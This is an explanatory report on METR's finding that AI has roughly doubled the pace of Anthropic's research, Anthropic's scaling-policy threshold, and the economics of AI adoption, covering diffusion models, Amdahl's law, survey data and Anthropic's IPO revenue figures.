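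METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes accounted for a larger share in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and rarely contributes entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic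 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold back further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this result, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

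Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to verify, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

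### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling the research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, as in the square-root example, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Because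 faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the factor needed may by now be about ten.

The tenfold figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weaker support than it looks. METR gives the polls almost no weight, and the figure would fall sharply if the true speed-up were 1.4 instead of 2.

The last step of Cotra's argument also shows that AI's help must keep growing to speed up progress permanently. Suppose AI made every researcher twice as productive but gave no further boost. In the growth model, software efficiency would get ahead of its old path by at most r doublings, and its growth rate would then return to its old value. On a chart of AI progress, this would look like a step rather than a permanently steeper line. If research input would otherwise triple every year, permanently doubling the pace of software progress requires research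 input to grow ninefold every year, so AI's contribution has to triple each year.

For this reason, it matters whether Anthropic's recent results show a single jump or a faster pace of progress. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could support a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models count against this. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore test the data points that best distinguish the two explanations.

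Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound. Better models would make researchers faster still, and simply extending this pattern would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That requires the loop to be above its threshold, and the staff polls don't show that it is. Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, 20 months before METR's assessment ended. At 15 points a year, the ECI rises by 25 points in that time. If researchers really became 12 times as productive over those 25 points, each point added about 10%, still well below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If Anthropic's models gained more than 25 points, as METR's results suggest, each point added even less. (These are averages, and the newest points may be worth more than the early ones.)

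If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, the time horizon still grows exponentially, with half the doubling time. METR's result is strong evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic, but only a further increase in the pace would show that growth is hyperbolic.

### Reasons the speed-up might be smaller

The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. A company that is behind its rivals can temporarily improve faster than they do by adopting methods that already work, and its pace is then weak evidence of how fast the best models improve. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. METR also suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because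 its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In the second case, 1.9 would be the more informative figure.

OpenAI's numbers fit a modest speed-up better. Its rate of 16.4 ECI points a year is only 1.2 times the 14 that Epoch AI measured across all developers, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd also noted that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the public index's existing trend. He thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by a large factor.

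Mowshowitz gives more weight to how far METR's finding exceeded expectations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A result well above informed predictions is a reason to distrust low estimates. However, most of these forecasters had only public data, and METR based much of its judgement on evidence they still can't see.

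Rising inputs could also explain the speed-up. A company that hires faster or gives its researchers more chips for experiments will improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in staff or in compute for experiments. METR also examined staff numbers, and its 80% estimate leaves room for causes other than AI. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, so readers can't check that attribution.

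The AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warns the speed-up might not extend to messier work. In an earlier METR study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote changes to existing programs that passed all the automatic tests, but the people who maintain those programs would have rejected roughly half of them. On the other hand, METR says AI may automate more of the research and speed up progress further.

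Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop requires only narrow capabilities. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in law firms and hospitals grew no faster than before, at least until the gains spread to work that is harder to check. The low success rates on real research tasks inside OpenAI suggest that even the narrow capabilities are incomplete. AI research involves deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as optimising programs whose speed a computer can measure.

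### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Whether progress speeds up by a factor of 1.9 or 2 can therefore determine whether the company reaches the threshold.

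Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

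METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR criticizes Anthropic's reasoning and considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

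Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

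## Why adoption usually lags behind what a technology can do

Anthropic's researchers can use a new model as soon as it works, sometimes months before anyone else. But a hospital or an insurance company may take as long as ever to adopt it, even if AI is improving twice as fast as before. Researchers have studied for decades how new technologies spread, and they usually find that adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

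### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing professor, published the best-known formula for this curve in 1969. He assumed that some people take up a new product on their own initiative and others because they see people around them using it. If F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product, the chance that a non-user adopts it in a given year is about

p + qF

where p is the pull of the product itself and q is the strength of imitation. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. As F grows, imitation makes each remaining non-user more likely to adopt, but fewer non-users remain. The number of new users per year therefore rises, peaks and falls. The peak comes

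ln(q/p) / (p + q)

years after launch. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (1990) found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 across more than 200 applications, which put the peak after about 6 years. With p = 0.005 and q = 0.15, it comes after about 22. The table shows the share of eventual users who have adopted in each case.

| Years after launch | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.005, q = 0.15 |
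|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 81% | 11% |
| 20 | over 99% | 41% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 77% |

Both curves have to level off by 100%, and their percentage growth falls from the start. An early chart still looks exponential because each year until the peak brings more new users than the last. In the faster case, the share grows by 77% in the third year, from 8.5% to 15%. At that rate, everyone would have adopted the product before the end of the seventh year, but the model puts the share at 55% by then.

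The model counts people who have adopted a product, however little they use it. It also holds p and q constant, although AI products keep getting better and cheaper. If those improvements doubled both numbers, every stage would take half as long, and the slower product would peak after 11 years instead of 22. Much of the dispute about AI adoption is about whether p and q depend mainly on how good AI models are or on the people and institutions that have to use them.

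### How long earlier technologies took

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. An S-shaped curve that rises from 5% to 50% in 20 years initially doubles about every five years.

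The economic gains took even longer to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's finding that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after that first station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

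Steam took even longer to affect productivity. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

These delays have become shorter. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. But this lag measures only how long a technology takes to reach a country, and the benefits can come much later. Electricity, for example, reached American factories decades before it made them much more productive.

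US Census Bureau surveys show the same S-shape in homes. About 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% had one in 2000. The internet spread faster, partly because many homes already had the computer and telephone line it needed. The share of households with internet access more than doubled from 18% in 1997 to 42% in 2000, then grew by only about a third, to 55%, by 2003.

The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent because studying it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from information technology. But he gives equal weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and to the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. A long wait therefore does not guarantee a large or lasting payoff.

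### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. People invent AI methods, build applications and adopt them, and then organisations, laws and social norms have to change before anyone can make full use of the technology. They think each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods wouldn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy. Their use of "normal" includes important technologies such as electricity and the internet.

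Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. The software company Epic's more complex tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients shows why institutions are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it caught in tests were ones that doctors had already begun to treat.

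Some knowledge also comes only from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, where better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. In offices, the obstacle is often tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each organisation, especially where privacy rules stop firms from sharing data.

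Better software can't make institutions agree to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide adds that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, so those steps rarely hold an organisation back.

### Radiologists and AI

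In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. The clinic also has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast, which he has since withdrawn.

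Slow adoption can't explain this, since the Mayo Clinic adopted AI aggressively. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, Narayanan notes that the profession's projected growth doesn't seem to come from anything radiologists are known to do better than AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. A simpler explanation is that, besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, perform biopsies and take responsibility for the reports they sign.

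Hospitals may also order more scans when reading them becomes faster. Suppose image reading took 40% of a radiologist's time and AI took over all of it. Each radiologist could then handle 1.67 times as many cases, and a hospital that also had 55% more radiologists could handle 2.6 times as many. If the Mayo Clinic's caseload grew by much less than that, its AI models have saved far less time than this example assumes.

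Hinton's forecast was clearly wrong about the date. But the Mayo Clinic's 250 models are probably mostly narrow tools, each for one kind of finding or measurement, so their record is weaker evidence about a general system that could read any scan, write the report and discuss it with the surgeon.

### Whether AI can skip the slow steps

An office today can use AI on the computers it already has, whereas a factory owner who wanted electricity in 1900 needed wiring, motors and often a new building. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. It concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history.

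*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that making a product available (deployment) is different from people adopting it (diffusion). Many of ChatGPT's first users were curious about something everyone was discussing, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million users. In the Bass model, a rush of curious early users means a high p, the rate at which people adopt independently of others. Later growth depends mostly on q, the influence of existing users on others, and two months of data provide almost no information about q. Still, growing from 100 to 200 million users in a year is fast by historical standards.

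Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Usage rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically. This supports their claim that a capability needs a good product around it, but it also shows that one software update can remove an obstacle that has lasted almost a year.

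The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that because AI resembles a person in some ways, a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal, with little reorganisation.

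Survey results differ widely on how deeply doctors use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and the 76% can hardly describe the same behaviour, and neither figure measures how often doctors who use AI rely on it.

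The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor guide to AI's importance. It cites the suspicion that a White House official used a chatbot to work out US tariffs, which would have taken a single session. The government denies this. A brief conversation can influence an important decision, but raising output across a whole economy requires changing many working hours. Hours of use therefore matter more for predicting productivity than for predicting influence.

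AI might also help to install itself. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's databases, then read the company's manuals and draft new procedures. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay about the dispute, suggests that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas firms had to rebuild jobs around earlier technologies. It also describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's proposal that once an AI had learned a star engineer's skills, judgement and tacit knowledge, the company could make a million copies of it. Each firm would then need to teach its unwritten rules only once, instead of to every new employee.

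So far, companies have needed people to fit AI models into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do this. Better agents will probably do more of the technical work, but they can't decide who is liable for an error or whether a regulator accepts the result.

The AI Futures Project also rejects self-driving cars as a precedent. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have taken a long time to develop because current AI needs so many examples, and future systems may need far fewer. This is a good argument about how quickly a car can learn to drive, but a weaker one about how quickly it can be proven safe. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator needs records from an enormous number of miles to tell a safe car from a slightly dangerous one, however quickly the car learned.

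Competition could weaken that caution. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that start-ups willing to ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, or countries with little regulation would adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. But Narayanan and Kapoor point to the self-driving industry, where Waymo had the strongest safety record and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Crashes are easy to see, though, and reckless firms may not lose business as quickly where the harm from an error is harder to trace.

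Criminals can skip most of the steps that slow adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that products, workflows and regulation all delay AI's effects on the labour market. But they conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI.

### Adoption inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project considers adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces much more important than adoption by everyone else. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models. If AI speeds up their research, capabilities can rise quickly while most other firms are still running trials. The group expects that superintelligence, once these companies have it, will help with the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The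 group concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, and that even an AI that keeps improving its own design can't remove them. But they conceded in a 2025 footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic have since given that concession more weight, although the findings don't show that recursive self-improvement can sustain itself.

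Adoption by other firms still matters to AI companies, because customers eventually have to pay for the chips. Slow adoption would probably slow research too, but only after a delay.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The Bass model supports this objection because it shows that rapid change can follow a slow start, though a slow start doesn't predict it. After five years, the slower product in the table had reached only 4% of its eventual users, and its steepest growth was still 17 years away.

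### The weakest link

Even a firm that adopts AI eagerly gains only as much as the rest of its work allows. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI takes over 50 of them completely, at no cost in human time. The worker still needs 50 hours for the rest and can therefore do two such jobs in the time one used to take. In general, if AI fully automates a share s of a job's working time and the rest is unchanged, output per worker rises to at most

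1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time automated | Human hours left per 100 | Largest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

This is stricter than the economic model in which eight times as much code doubled research output, because in that model extra code could partly make up for a shortage of everything else. If coding takes a third of researchers' time and nothing can replace the other two thirds, coding eight times as fast multiplies output by only 1.4, and even instant coding would multiply it by only 1.5.

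The table also leaves out the time spent checking the AI's work. Suppose checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand. If 90% of a 100-hour job is automated, the worker spends 10 hours on the remaining tasks and 9 on checking, so output rises about 5 times instead of 10. With 99% automated, it rises about 9 times instead of 100. Even full automation would raise output only tenfold unless checking also got faster.

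As s approaches 1, each extra percentage point raises the limit far more. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, from 50 times to 100 times, just as automating the first half of the job doubled output. If AI took over another ten percentage points of a job every year, the limit would reach 2 times after five years and 10 times after nine. The limit would grow hyperbolically even though automation grew linearly. If the human share instead halved every year, the limit would double every year, which is exponential growth.

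Modest gains today don't rule out very large ones later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the US firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions, so most adopters were probably still at an early stage, where gains are small. Gains could also level off partway. If the law requires a person to do the last 10% of a job, the gain on that job can't exceed tenfold, however capable the models become.

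When s reaches 1, the job takes no human time. AI then replaces the worker, and a firm can expand by running more copies instead of hiring. Its output depends on chips, electricity, materials and the number of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen across the whole economy at once. When a task is automated, its product usually gets much cheaper, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of that work to be directing and supervising AI systems. The AI Futures Project doubts that AI will remain limited enough for people to supervise it this way.

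Fully automating one job can still leave a bottleneck elsewhere. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, development would still take six years, making it only 1.67 times as fast. To go faster, researchers would have to shorten the trials, whose length depends on how long patients take to respond and how much evidence regulators demand.

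## How fast people and firms have taken up AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of data on how people and firms have taken up generative AI. Most working-age Americans now use it, but most American firms still don't. Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year.

### People who use AI

Sam Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, twice as many as that February. This is OpenAI's own count, which nobody audits, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day.

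To measure what share of Americans use AI, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of people aged 18 to 64 every quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) counts anyone who says they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. Their series for workers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, counts those who say they use it for their jobs. The table also includes their estimates of working hours and the August 2026 results from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. All the figures are self-reported.

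| Measure | Second half of 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Working hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Working hours it saves | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

(Narayanan and Kapoor's 40% for August 2024 comes from an early version of this research.)

The share of workers who use AI at work changed by almost five percentage points between May and August. Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Still, this is only one quarter, and comparing each August with the previous one gives a steadier picture. Use at work rose by 4.1 points in the first year and 3.1 in the second, while use of any kind rose by 9.9 points and then 6.3. This growth is closer to linear than exponential, and for use of any kind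 it already seems to be slowing.

Other surveys disagree about whether AI use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three. Gallup's and one other show continued growth, while the third shows a decline. In February 2026, Gallup found that half of US employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

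Generative AI has still spread faster than earlier computer technology. According to Harvard's tracker, it reached about 44% of workers about three and a half years after its first mass-market product, while personal computers took about ten. Product Impact Pod's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Just Dropped* (2026) relays Stanford's finding that generative AI reached 53% of the population in three years, faster than the PC or the internet. But people could try ChatGPT for free on devices they already had, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much they rely on it.

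### How much of their work people do with it

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI for work in the previous week. If those workers have a 40-hour week, they spent about six and a half hours using AI and saved a little over two, so they got about 35% more done during the hours they used it.

These savings are users' own estimates. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick and colleagues asked users how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. People can easily get this wrong. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI raised their productivity.

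Almost every kind of work has some AI users, but few kinds have a majority. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises a study that asked workers which of the main tasks in their occupation they do with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. Computer and information research scientists have the highest share of users, at 87%. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61% predicted from the content of their work, while 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted share.

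Within most occupations, some people use AI and others doing almost the same work don't. AI is evidently good enough to help with that work, so adoption could grow much more even if the models stopped improving. Workers who have used AI for at least six months also use it for more of their tasks, so use seems to increase with experience.

### Firms that use AI

In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of firms that reported using AI in any business function in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers every 12 weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the results.

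The Bureau has changed this question twice in a year. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes by February 2026 to the broader question that replaced it. A chart joining the two would therefore show a false surge. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and noted that this was formerly called AI. The answers have barely changed so far, with 24.2% in the first survey and 25.0% in the second.

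Other surveys find far more users. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) also surveys people in business. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
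|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, October 2026 | US employers, with each firm counting equally | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | US employers, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs | Former participants in its programme | 86% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |

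The Census Bureau's main figure gives every firm equal weight, and many American employers are restaurants, builders and shops with a handful of staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI that winter from 18% to 32%. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. The Goldman Sachs sample consists of owners who signed up for business training, so they are probably keener than most owners.

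The choice of whom to survey can even reverse a ranking of AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, note that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead. The Census series is best for judging the speed of adoption, because the Census Bureau has asked a large, representative sample the same question two dozen times.

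### When half of US firms might use AI

The Census Bureau's figure rose from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. The projected date for reaching 50% depends on the curve used to extend the trend.

At a linear rate of half a point a month, adoption would take 56 months, or 4.7 years, to cover the remaining 28 points. With exponential growth of about 2.5% a month, it would take 2.7 years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage each month. That ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in those eight months, and at the same rate it would reach 1, which is 50% adoption, in 3.4 years.

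More recent figures make all three dates earlier. The table shows the results of fitting each curve to all 24 surveys from mid-November to early October, before the Bureau changed the wording.

| Curve | 50% date, using data to July | 50% date, using all 24 surveys | Typical distance from the data | Forecast for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2031 | January 2030 | 0.50 points | 32% |
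| Logistic | November 2029 | February 2029 | 0.45 points | 34% |
| Exponential | April 2029 | August 2028 | 0.44 points | 35% |

The dates moved by eight to 14 months, partly because the first estimate used only two rounded values and partly because adoption sped up. The share rose by 2.5 points over the first 12 surveys and by 5.1 over the last 12, so the straight line fits slightly worse. The difference in fit is only 0.06 points, much smaller than the 1.4 points by which the share once fell between consecutive surveys. A year from now, the three forecasts will still be only about three points apart, but for October 2028 the straight line gives 40%, the logistic curve 46% and the exponential 53%.

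The ceiling on adoption is also a guess. If only 45% of firms ever find a use for AI, the share will never reach 50%. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, only a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the latest results. But a large majority of the surveyed firms already use AI, so adoption has less room to grow among them than among the small employers in the Census sample.

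Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption six months ahead. In 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Nobody has yet been able to check their three-year forecasts this way.

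### Why revenue grows so much faster than the number of users

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, contains the best public accounts of an AI company's growth. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, the second-quarter figure from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and the third-quarter figure from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that total for the half-year, and subtracting the second-quarter figure from it gives the first quarter's.

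| Period | Revenue | Growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4× |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9× |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 36× |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 4.6× |

US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but quarterly figures can be unaudited. Run rates are even less reliable. Anthropic put its run rate at $81 billion at the end of October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) points out that a run rate scales up recent business and isn't reported revenue. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts because it has filed for its listing confidentially, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue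 was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

A supplier's revenue equals its number of customers multiplied by what each spends on average. In the exponential fitted to the Census data, the number of firms using AI grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If a supplier's customer count grew at the same rate, increasing its revenue tenfold in a year would require each customer to spend almost seven times as much on average.

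Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending by even more than that. Kahawatungu reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was almost 15 times that of a year earlier. If growth was similar in the year to September, those older customers brought in about three fifths of its revenue. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900, and they include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Many of these firms probably used AI already, so their extra spending would not show up in the Census survey.

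Much of the revenue growth comes from coding, where Claude Code can work for hours on one instruction. This uses a lot of paid computing without adding to the hours workers spend with AI, so revenue can multiply while the share of firms using AI and the share of working hours spent with it rise slowly.

Some of Anthropic's customers are AI companies, such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool that runs on other developers' models. When a programmer pays Cursor and Cursor pays Anthropic, both companies record revenue, so adding up the industry's sales counts some of the money twice. Part of what these customers spend may also come from investors rather than users. How long Anthropic's growth lasts depends heavily on the share of its revenue that comes from such customers, since start-ups would have to cut back if they lost their funding.

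### How long revenue can keep multiplying

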